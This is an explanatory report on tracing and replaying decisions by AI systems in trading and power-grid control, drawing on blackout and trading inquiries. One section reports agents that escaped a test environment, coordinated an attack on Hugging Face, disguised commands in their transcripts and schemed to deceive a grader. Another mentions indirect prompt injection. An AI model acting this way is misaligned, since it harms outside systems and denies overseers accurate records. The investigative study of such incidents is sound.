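# Can AI decisions in autonomous trading and critical infrastructure control be traced step by step?

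## What does it mean to trace an AI decision step by step?

Traceability is the ability to follow a result back through the steps that produced it. Food inspectors trace a contaminated batch back to a farm, and aircraft engineers trace a part to its drawing and test certificate. For software that makes its own decisions, such as whether to sell shares or change the voltage on a power line, traceability means that someone can later establish what data the software received, what it computed from them, which limits it checked the action against, and why it chose that action over others.

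For most of the history of automation, the last item was usually easy to obtain. Programmers wrote the rules, so anyone with the code could look up why a program had sold. Newer systems learn their behaviour from data or trial and error, so nobody wrote the rules they follow. A firm may have a complete log of such a system and still be unable to tell a regulator, a customer or an engineer why it acted as it did.

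### Three kinds of system

A fixed-rule program follows instructions that people wrote and that do not change through learning, such as "if the price drops 3% below what we paid, sell half." For any given decision, a programmer can find and read the lines that ran, even if the program is enormous or fails in a way that surprises its makers.

A learned controller is a small neural network that turns measurements directly into actions. Engineers usually train it by trial and error in a simulation. A neural network is arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum on (in one common design, it passes on zero if the sum is negative):

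output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the action. Over many thousands of attempts, training adjusts the weights to favour actions that scored well. A controller with ten measurements, two layers of 64 units and one output has 4,929 weights and constants. A patient person could redo the whole calculation by hand, but would not find a rule like "raise the voltage before the evening peak" written among those numbers.

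The rest of this report uses an invented example of a learned controller. It controls the voltage on a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to the streets around it, by adjusting the transformer at the substation. The voltage has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. The controller reads ten measurements, including the voltage at both ends of the line, the air temperature and the time. Late one afternoon, the voltage is 1.01 at the end near the substation and 0.96 at the far end. The controller raises the voltage by 0.02, which brings the two ends to 1.03 and 0.98.

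A language model agent is much more complicated. It is built around a large language model, which works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Besides weighted sums like the one above, the layers contain an operation called attention, which updates the numbers at each position using information from earlier positions. The final output is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, so a full printout would fill a library rather than a booklet.

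To make an agent, developers run a model in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), describes the common pattern. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, adds the outcome to its memory, and repeats these steps until some condition ends the run. The reasoning often takes the form of a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer or action. To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to fetch a price or place an order, and the surrounding program carries it out. An error in an early round can carry over into all the later ones, so a trace of the final order has to cover every round.

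The second invented example is an agent of this sort that manages shares for a small fund. It has an instruction to keep risk low and a limit of $250,000 on each order. One morning it fetches the fund's holdings, a price and three news articles, writes a paragraph about a lawsuit mentioned in one of the articles, and sells 5,000 shares at $40. The order is worth $200,000, and no person approved it.

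### Five things that go by the name of a trace

When a vendor offers "full traceability" for the share sale, it could be offering any of the following.

| Term | What it is | In the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Event record | A time-stamped log of what the system received, sent and did, without any account of why | 09:31:04, three articles received. 09:31:52, order sent: sell 5,000 at $40 |
| Replay | Running the same software on the same recorded inputs to obtain exactly the same output and intermediate values | The same articles and the same random numbers go in, and the same paragraph and the same order come out |
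| Check record | The log of each constraint check, meaning each test of a proposed action against a stated limit before the action takes effect | Maximum order value, rule version 4: $200,000 against $250,000, passed, order released |
| Causal explanation | An account of which inputs and internal steps made the system decide as it did, such that changing them would change the decision | Without the article about the lawsuit, the agent would have kept the shares |
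| Stated reasons | What the model writes about why it acts, before, during or after the decision | "The lawsuit makes this stock too risky to hold" |

The bottom two rows look alike, and treating them as the same thing causes a lot of confusion. The sentence about the lawsuit is more text from the model. It may be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the decision, or it may be a post-hoc narrative, a plausible account that came afterwards and has little to do with the cause. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish narratives that "merely rationalize an outcome" from explanations that offer testable evidence. One can roughly test the lawsuit explanation by removing the article, running the agent again a number of times, and checking whether it still sells. If it sells just as often without the article, the lawsuit did not make the difference. Researchers have run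 experiments of this kind on chains of thought.

The gap is plainer in the feeder example, where a utility can have the first three kinds of trace complete. The event record holds the ten readings, the command and the time. Replay works to the last digit because it only repeats a few thousand multiplications. The check record shows that 1.03 and 0.98 both passed against a range of 0.95 to 1.05. But these traces don't show why the controller raised the voltage. The far end was at 0.96, which is within the range, so no limit required a change.

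Perhaps demand in the simulation always rose at that hour and pulled the voltage down, so raising it early helped. Perhaps the temperature sensor has stuck at a winter value, and the network responded as if the evening were cold. Or perhaps the controller responded to the voltage reading and would have done the same at midnight. The three records fit each explanation equally well. The difference would matter a great deal to an engineer, because the first is good practice and the second is a fault that might push the line past 1.05 on another day.

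With replay, the engineer can change the temperature in the recorded inputs, run the network again and see whether the command changes. But somebody has to think of this experiment, run it and interpret the result, which covers only one afternoon and doesn't show what the controller will do in general. A fixed-rule program wouldn't need the experiment, because the line "if the far end is below 0.97, raise by 0.02" would be the explanation. The learned controller outputs only a number and gives no reasons for it, true or false. The language model agent gives pages of reasons, but its internal computation is far too large for anyone to read through.

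A further question for all five is whether the record is genuine, since a log can be incomplete or altered.

These distinctions help in reading the emerging standards for AI agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting of AI developers, academics and government safety institutes that Singapore hosted in May 2026, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, which means that an agent's decisions and actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", both while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces". Those who deploy the agent should make the logs tamper-evident and set up alerts on them. Where several agents work together,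 the operator of the coordinating layer has to keep their separate trails coherent. The companion report finds that regulators in several jurisdictions are converging on much the same requirement.

Most of that list is a record of events, which ordinary engineering can supply. The reasoning traces are harder. Bengio and colleagues include in them how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A developer can record the model's stated reasons by saving the text in which it sets out a goal or dismisses a plan. Logging software can also record that the agent fetched an article and what the model wrote about it, but it can't directly record how the article influenced the decision, because that is a question of causation. Google's guidance on secure agents, which the companion report cites as a leading example, calls for intermediate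 reasoning steps only "where feasible", which seems more realistic. It also warns that attackers may target the logs, since they may hold users' inputs and other sensitive data.

### What makes each setting hard

In trading, the first obstacle to tracing is speed. The fastest firms react to a price change within microseconds (millionths of a second), and writing a detailed log can make a firm slower than a competitor that doesn't keep one. Language models are far too slow for this, so fixed-rule programs and very small neural networks make the decisions at that pace. An agent like the one in the invented example works over seconds or minutes, so speed is a weaker reason for it not to keep a detailed log.

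Secrecy is another obstacle. A trading strategy makes money only while others can't copy or anticipate it, so a firm has every reason to keep outsiders from seeing the record they would need to check its decisions. The firm also has adversaries who profit when its system errs and who supply some of the system's input. A trader can place orders he means to cancel, to suggest demand that isn't there. Someone can plant text in a web page in the hope that an agent reading the page will treat it as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues single out this attack, indirect prompt injection, among the ways to hijack an agent's planning. The event record would accurately log the planted sentence among thousands of others, but an investigator would still have to recognise it as an attack.

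A fund that loses money on a bad trade can often buy the shares back, but a bad switching command can burn out a transformer or cut the power to a hospital. Al-Refai and colleagues list cascading outages and physical harm among the consequences of failure in critical infrastructure, and point out that an agent's actions may be irreversible. The advantage of a check that blocks a bad command over a record that explains the accident afterwards is therefore greater in infrastructure control than in trading.

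Utilities also keep power equipment in service for decades, and many of these devices have little memory, clocks that drift, or communication protocols that can't verify who sent a command. The event record may therefore have gaps even before an AI is added. Any recording and checking an operator adds must also fit within the time available to respond, which varies widely. A protective relay, which detects a fault and triggers a breaker to disconnect the line, has to respond within hundredths of a second. Correcting the voltage on a feeder can usually wait several seconds or a minute.

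### Advising and acting in 2026

An AI system can propose a sale or a switching operation for a person to carry out or reject, or it can send the order itself. When a person decides, their judgement is part of what needs explaining, and no log captures it. The same model can do either, depending on how its operator has set it up.

At Robinhood, a US broker for small investors, a single setting separates the two. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported the company's May 2026 announcement that customers could let AI agents trade for them from a separate account, where an agent can use only the money deposited there. Customers at first had to connect their own agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that links AI systems to outside data and services. By early July they had opened more than 70,000 accounts, and The Information's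 *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* (2026) reported that an agent could carry out a strategy without a human approving each transaction.

In late September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app for people with no technical knowledge. By default, these agents need approval for each trade, but the customer can turn that requirement off at any time. The company also plans a feature called Loops, in which an agent repeats standing instructions around the clock. Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day.

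Roberts (2026) described that second number in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood's figure is for uses of its tools, which supply market data as well as place orders. Thirty million trades a day would be about 200 per customer, which is hard to believe given how customers were using the accounts. A company vice president told The Information in July that they were largely treating them as a place to experiment, and that some were using them mainly for research.

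The sums are small so far. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the call. Agents therefore had access to about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers held on the platform. None of these figures counts the trades that agents placed without approval, which would be the most useful number. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the other firms that let customers connect their own agents.

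Professional trading firms have long used machines to handle individual orders, mostly through fixed-rule programs. Some systems now use machine learning. Royal Bank of Canada introduced Aiden in 2020, which its developers trained by trial and error to split a client's large order into small ones. Other firms have language models write trading code, which then runs as an ordinary program. Firms are secretive, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how common these practices are. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2024 and found some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, but full autonomy in only 2%. The survey covered insurers and high-street banks as well as traders, and it predates current AI agents, so the 2% figure is probably out of date.

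On the grid, too, relays and voltage regulators have acted for decades with nobody signing off each operation, but they follow fixed rules, and systems that learn are new. Al-Refai and colleagues describe language model agents as "increasingly proposed" for critical engineering, and they find a mismatch between what real operations require and the benchmarks researchers use to validate such agents. The tools that reach control rooms tend to advise staff rather than control equipment. California's grid operator, for example, said in 2025 that it would pilot Genie, a language model tool from the software firm OATI that reads outage reports for the operator's staff. Since 2019, RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has organised competitions in which learned controllers operate a simulated power network.

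Machine learning has got further in controlling real equipment where one company owns the whole plant. In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and its staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018, the system was applying the settings directly every five minutes. The local control system checked each instruction against a list of safety limits before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time.

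## Could investigators explain past failures from the records they had?

Official inquiries are a good test of how useful records are, because investigators usually have more time, staff and legal power than people questioning an ordinary decision. The major inquiries into blackouts and trading failures mostly involved fixed-rule programs and simple protective devices. Investigators could usually establish which machine had acted and when, once they had dealt with wrong clocks and missing logs. They found it harder to explain outcomes that no single machine had produced. In 2026, researchers investigating a group of language model agents could also read the agents' own reasoning, but they remained unsure about the agents' motives.

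### Missing logs and wrong clocks in 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power failed across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that the outage affected about 50 million people and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion in the United States.

The trouble had started almost two hours earlier in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, a utility. Operators relied on software that sounded an alarm and wrote a log entry when equipment left its normal state. At about 14:14 this software stalled. It had no alarm for its own failure, so the operators took the silence to mean all was well. The server running it failed at 14:41. A backup took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted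 the main server at 15:08 and saw from its diagnostics that every process was running. The alarms still weren't working, but the staff didn't ask the control room about them.

FirstEnergy's event record therefore had a gap in the period the investigators most needed to examine. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had switched off and on again, and FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. The rest of FirstEnergy's system had still been collecting measurements and sending them to other organisations. The investigators also had recordings of phone calls and could interview the staff.

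Putting the records in order was harder. Robertson and Boston's retrospective on the blackout in an engineering magazine says that reconstructing the sequence of events took three months, and that clocks in different control areas disagreed by several minutes. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, a trade press report, says the recorded times of simultaneous events differed by up to seven minutes. The decisive line in Ohio tripped at 16:05:57, and by 16:12 the grid had broken into separate islands. A seven-minute error is longer than that whole sequence, so an effect could easily appear in the logs before its cause.

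Investigators asked regional grid operators about independently owned power stations, but the operators often hadn't recorded whether a station was running or how much it was producing. Some operators also objected that the data they did have was commercially confidential.

Being able to read a fixed-rule program is a great advantage, but it doesn't make every failure quick to explain. FirstEnergy's analysis suggested that the stalled software had got stuck while processing one alarm, but did not explain why. GE, which had supplied the software, spent weeks going through the code with its consultants before they found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program try to change the same data at the same moment. Because the fault depended on timing, the engineers had to slow the system down before they could reproduce it.

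The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended that every facility whose data might be needed in an investigation should have recorders with clocks set by GPS. It judged the cost modest. The *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014) recounts the effort to turn this into a binding rule, which took more than a decade. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, found in 2005 that its standards didn't cover the clocks on equipment already installed. It drafted two new standards in 2006, but the federal energy regulator regarded one of them as a template for each region to fill in. A full replacement, PRC-002-2, was not approved until 2015.

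NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements* is a standard meant to ensure adequate data for analysing disturbances. Owners must record when the circuit breakers at selected points open or close. Fault recorders take at least 16 samples of the electrical waveform per cycle, and slower recorders follow voltage, frequency and power flow over longer periods. A draft discussed by NERC (2006) would have required clocks to be within one millisecond of universal time, but the eventual standard allowed two milliseconds.

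These records would have saved the 2003 investigators much of their three months. When a relay with fixed settings opens the breaker, an engineer can also explain why by comparing the recorded current with those settings. A learned controller would have no such setting to look up. The standard also doesn't cover the controller in the invented feeder example, because it applies to the high-voltage network rather than the lines that run down streets.

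NERC has also had to extend its recording rules to solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through inverters (electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current). In several disturbances, inverter software unexpectedly cut output. When NERC (2024) proposed a separate standard for these plants, it explained that most of the plants involved in the disturbances lacked adequate monitoring data and were not required to keep it. The regulator approved the standard, PRC-028-1, in early 2025, with deadlines for existing plants running to 2030.

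### Knight Capital: a full explanation, too late

Investigators could explain the failure at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, almost completely from the records. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's order-routing system began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes it made about four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in an order of October 2013.

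Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers that needed it and missed the last one. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg broke a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, it sent small orders without end. The four million trades came from 212 customer orders.

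Investigators could connect each step to a line of code, a server or a date. This is a full causal explanation, because copying the new code to the eighth server would have prevented the loss.

But none of this helped Knight while it was losing money. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff couldn't find the fault, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers behave like the eighth. Knight had enough evidence to explain the failure well, but nobody put it together within 45 minutes.

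The case did not lead directly to a new rule on recording orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under its existing rule on brokers' access to markets, which concerns checks rather than logs. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their technology, keep records and report failures. The regulation does not cover most brokers. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

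### The Flash Crash and the records it led to

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Some shares in well-known companies traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint staff report on 30 September, nearly five months later.

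Investigators could study the futures market in fine detail because one exchange ran it and kept a record of every order. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records, which SEC staff had to collect and match. Trading firms then had to explain in interviews why their programs had stopped buying. Many of the programs had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and the firms' staff had decided whether to restart them.

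The joint report treated one large sale as central. An investment fund was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

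CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, disputed that the fund's sale was to blame, pointing out that the sale was a small share of total volume. In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in west London. They alleged that on the day of the crash he had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, in order to push prices down. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The 2010 report doesn't mention him, although the exchange already had his orders in its records.

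An order that a trader always intended to cancel looks the same in an event record as one he cancelled after changing his mind. A pattern of thousands of cancellations can arouse suspicion, but prosecutors also relied on emails in which Sarao asked for software that would keep his orders just out of reach of buyers. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed, even though regulators have had the order records for more than 16 years.

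Because share-trading records had been hard to assemble, the SEC ordered the exchanges in 2012 to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in US shares and listed options. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The database tracks each order from the customer through every broker and exchange until it is executed or cancelled. It doesn't cover futures, so records of the market where the 2010 fall began are still separate.

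The European Union's MiFID II rules, which have applied to investment firms and trading venues since January 2018, come closer to identifying the decision-maker. For each trade, a firm reports one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that chose how to execute it. The firm must give each algorithm its own code and use it consistently.

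| Rules | What a firm or utility records | Required clock accuracy | Closest thing to a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail (US shares and options) | Every order, change, routing, cancellation and trade, linked to a customer | 50 milliseconds for most brokers' systems, 100 microseconds for exchanges | Handling instructions attached to the order |
| MiFID II (EU) | Orders and trades, with the people and algorithms responsible | 100 microseconds for high-frequency firms, 1 millisecond for most other electronic trading, 1 second for trading by voice | The code of the algorithm that made the decision |
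| PRC-002 (North American grid) | Breaker positions, waveforms, voltage, frequency and power flow | 2 milliseconds | The electrical conditions when the breaker moved |

Under either set of trading rules, the invented share sale would leave a precise record of the order for 5,000 shares at $40 and the trades that followed. The European record would also include a code for the agent. Neither record would contain the news article about the lawsuit, and the agent could sell for a different reason the next day under the same code. The European rule predates agents of this kind, and it is unclear whether a firm would need a new code each time it rewrote the agent's instructions or its supplier updated the model.

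Recent legal changes have not added the reasons for trading decisions to the records. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send the names, addresses and birth years of most individual US customers to the audit trail, because of worries about privacy and hacking. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's arrangement for sharing the audit trail's costs. The EU replaced its regulation on clock synchronization in 2025 and extended the duty to more kinds of firm, including those that publish trade data.

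### When nobody's record contains the cause

Even if investigators in 2010 had had a perfect record of every trading program, including its code, the cause of the crash would still have been hard to find in any single program. They could have explained each program's orders. The fund's program, for example, sold more when volume rose, so if other firms traded 100,000 contracts in a minute, it would try to sell roughly 9,000 in the next. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, they increased the volume, and the program sold faster into a market with few real buyers. The program's rule was simple, and the danger came from what the other programs were doing, which the fund's own records would have shown only as a rise in volume.

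Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power on 28 April 2025. The first power stations disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a panel of experts from grid companies and regulators. The panel gathered data from power stations, large users and network operators, and published a factual account after five months, as announced in ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). In its 472-page final report, published on 20 March 2026, the panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and power stations that disconnected or reduced output quickly (ENTSO-E, 2026).

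Power stations have protection that disconnects them if the voltage rises too high, to prevent damage to equipment. In the final stage of the failure in Spain, these disconnections left fewer stations connected and less power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage further and caused more stations to disconnect. Each device could have a good record of why it acted, such as "voltage above limit, disconnected". An investigator who read only that record might conclude that the device had worked correctly, and might well be right.

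The evidence on small solar installations was incomplete. The October account described an apparent rise in demand of about 300 megawatts on local networks in the minute before the collapse. Investigators couldn't yet tell whether people had started using more electricity or rooftop panels had stopped producing it, because the two look the same from the transmission grid. European rules require fault recorders on larger new power stations, but not on homes with rooftop solar.

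Data that the panel later obtained from solar equipment manufacturers showed that many inverters had switched off because of high voltage during certain periods that day, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Small installations could do this even while the transmission grid's voltage was within its limits. The manufacturers' records were closer to an explanation than a breaker position would have been, because they included the rule that the inverter had applied. But nobody had designed them for the grid operator's use, and the panel got its answer many months late.

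AI could make such interactions more common. RAND, a US research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while increasing the number of operators equipped with AI. The grid performed well at first, but performance began to slip as "a critical mass of AI-enabled operators" took hold. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand those actions and respond.

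This result comes from a simulation, and RAND's public account doesn't give the size of the drop or the share of operators at which it began. Real operators might also adapt by sharing their plans. But the finding doesn't depend on any AI system being faulty, so the grid could perform worse even if every operator kept a complete record of sensible decisions.

To explain an outcome of this sort, investigators need records from all the participants on a common clock and a way to work out what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. On a power grid, they can calculate this from physics. Investigators of the 2003 blackout built a computer model of the network to work out which lines were at risk after each failure. They also found that existing planning models had been too optimistic about how customers' equipment would behave, so the answers depended on how accurate the model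 was. Markets are harder to simulate because a trader who sees a different price may react in a way no equation predicts.

### Reading the reasoning of agents that went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The agents were meant to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

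OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. The researchers and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the researchers' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

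The outside researchers had far more insight into the agents' decisions than earlier investigators had into the decisions of any trading program. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

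The underlying event record was poor by the standards of finance. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover these with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them and checked the method against exact times for 20 actions. European traders have to record times more precisely than this, even for orders taken by telephone. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because the computing environment had reset.

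In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent disguised actions so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious experiments. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out. The trading and grid inquiries dealt with failed and missing logs, but not with an automated system that altered its own logs.

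Investigators could see from the agents' reasoning text that a false belief lay behind their behavior, which would have been very hard to guess from a record of actions alone. Early on, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their test tasks and could have scored full marks by submitting them. Instead they spent days on elaborate projects to deceive the marking system, and went into Hugging Face partly to look for information about it. Their chains of thought showed that they believed the marking system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had no such check.

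Even so, Wijk and colleagues were careful about motive. They wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the marking system rather than to steal answers. In support, they took 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label the motives each one expressed:

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marking system, or access to it | 97 |
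| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since most agents expressed several motives, the model also had to choose a main one. It picked the marking system for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The researchers thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look at earlier attempts to learn how the marking worked. They did not have time to check the labels carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were hoping to find something useful.

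These counts also cover only stated reasons. To test those reasons, the researchers would have had to rerun the internal model after telling it, for example, that nobody would read the transcripts. They couldn't, because OpenAI had shut the model down after the incident and closed it even to its own research staff.

The agents' actions give some independent but ambiguous evidence about whether their stated motives were real. One important coordinating agent asked others to look for a possible link between Hugging Face's systems and the software in its test. They found none, and the coordinating agent seemed to stop pursuing the idea. That is what one would expect if its stated motive were real, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of its computing budget.

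Interaction complicated the explanation here too. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with that same coordinator, often through several intermediaries. The reason for one agent's action could therefore be in another agent's transcript. The connections between the traders of 2010 were much harder to follow, because those traders had affected each other mainly through prices and volumes, while these agents had communicated in writing.

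The volume of text was the biggest practical obstacle. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading at an ordinary pace needs around 50 hours for one million, so reading 1,300 transcripts of even that length would take more than 30 working years. The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

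Wijk and colleagues also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, around 01:30 on 12 July. They suspected that some outside process had shut the agents down, but didn't know what it was. They could ask OpenAI for data but had no direct access to its infrastructure.

The scope OpenAI had agreed to did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR has argued for investigations that would look for the training runs responsible, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists more monitoring of chains of thought among the company's planned measures. This would help staff notice such reasoning sooner, provided that agents keep writing it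 down.

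## Can every computation behind a decision be recorded and replayed?

An operator could save every number that a small learned controller computes and keep years of these records on an ordinary disk. For a large language model, the same recording takes up hundreds of gigabytes per decision, so it makes more sense to save the inputs and settings and repeat the computation if someone asks about the decision. Since 2025, engineers have found ways to make a language model's computation repeat exactly, but these methods only work for people who control the machine the model runs on.

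### The size of a full recording

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce. A learned controller with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 units each produces 512 activations per step. At four bytes each, they take up 2,048 bytes. If the controller acts once a second, it takes 86,400 steps a day and produces about 177 MB of activations. The feeder controller in the invented example is smaller, with 64 units per layer. At the same pace, recording its activations, ten readings and command would take 48 MB a day. A year of these records would fit on a cheap memory stick.

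A language model with 70 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer has two main parts. One is attention, and the other is a feed-forward block, which widens the list to 28,672 numbers and narrows it again. What counts as a full recording is partly a matter of definition, but suppose it holds the following for every token in every layer:

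- six lists of 8,192 numbers (the input and output of each main part, and two intermediate results within attention)
- two lists of 1,024 numbers, which attention keeps for later tokens to use
- three lists of 28,672 numbers from inside the feed-forward block

At two bytes per number, the total for one token is:

80 × (6 × 8,192 + 2 × 1,024 + 3 × 28,672) × 2 bytes ≈ 22 MB

An agent that reads and writes 10,000 tokens before it acts would therefore produce about 220 GB, more than the 140 GB that the model's weights occupy. This excludes the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. With 64 sets of these per layer, they would add about 510 GB, and that amount grows with the square of the number of tokens.

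An investigator could easily buy a disk big enough to record one decision. But a fund making 100 such decisions a day would need 22 TB of storage a day, or more than 5,000 TB in a year of trading, even without those extra numbers. A server generating 1,000 tokens a second for all its users would have to write 22 GB every second. Even with enough storage, investigators might not be able to make sense of the numbers.

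### Saving only what replay needs

Nearly all of this data is redundant, because someone with the text and the same weights can recompute the 220 GB of activations later. The 10,000 tokens of text fit into about 40 KB, and one copy of the weights is enough for every decision the model made.

Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, lists what a repeatable result can depend on, including the weights, the random seeds and the way the hardware handles numbers. An agent's operator also has to save everything that reached the agent from outside while it ran. For the share sale, the replay record would look something like this:

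| What to save | In the share sale | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory | The instruction to keep risk low, the $250,000 limit, the descriptions of the tools, any notes from earlier days | The model reads all of these along with the news |
| Tool results | The holdings, the price and the full text of the three articles, in the order they arrived | A web address isn't enough, because the publisher can edit or delete the article |
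| Model | The exact weights, and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens | One product name can cover several versions |
| Random choices | The seed (the number that starts the random generator) and the setting for how random the choice of token is | With another seed, the model may pick a different word at any point |
| Software | The versions and settings of the program that runs the loop and the program that runs the model | An update can change how the computer rounds |
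| Hardware | The type and number of chips | Different chips may add numbers in a different order |
| Clock | The date and time given to the agent | The agent might otherwise treat fresh news as old |

During the replay, test software has to answer the agent's requests with the saved results. If it passed the requests on to the broker, the agent would sell another 5,000 shares.

Alnasir also points out that a log of the software's steps doesn't show why it took those steps instead of others. For example, if the fund's program sells only when the model rates a risk above 0.7, the record needs to include the rating and the threshold as well as the sale.

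### Why the same inputs can give a different answer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

A language model adds up thousands of products to get a single activation. To save time, the chip splits each long sum into parts, computes them simultaneously and combines the results. If it splits the sum differently the next time, the last digits of the total may change.

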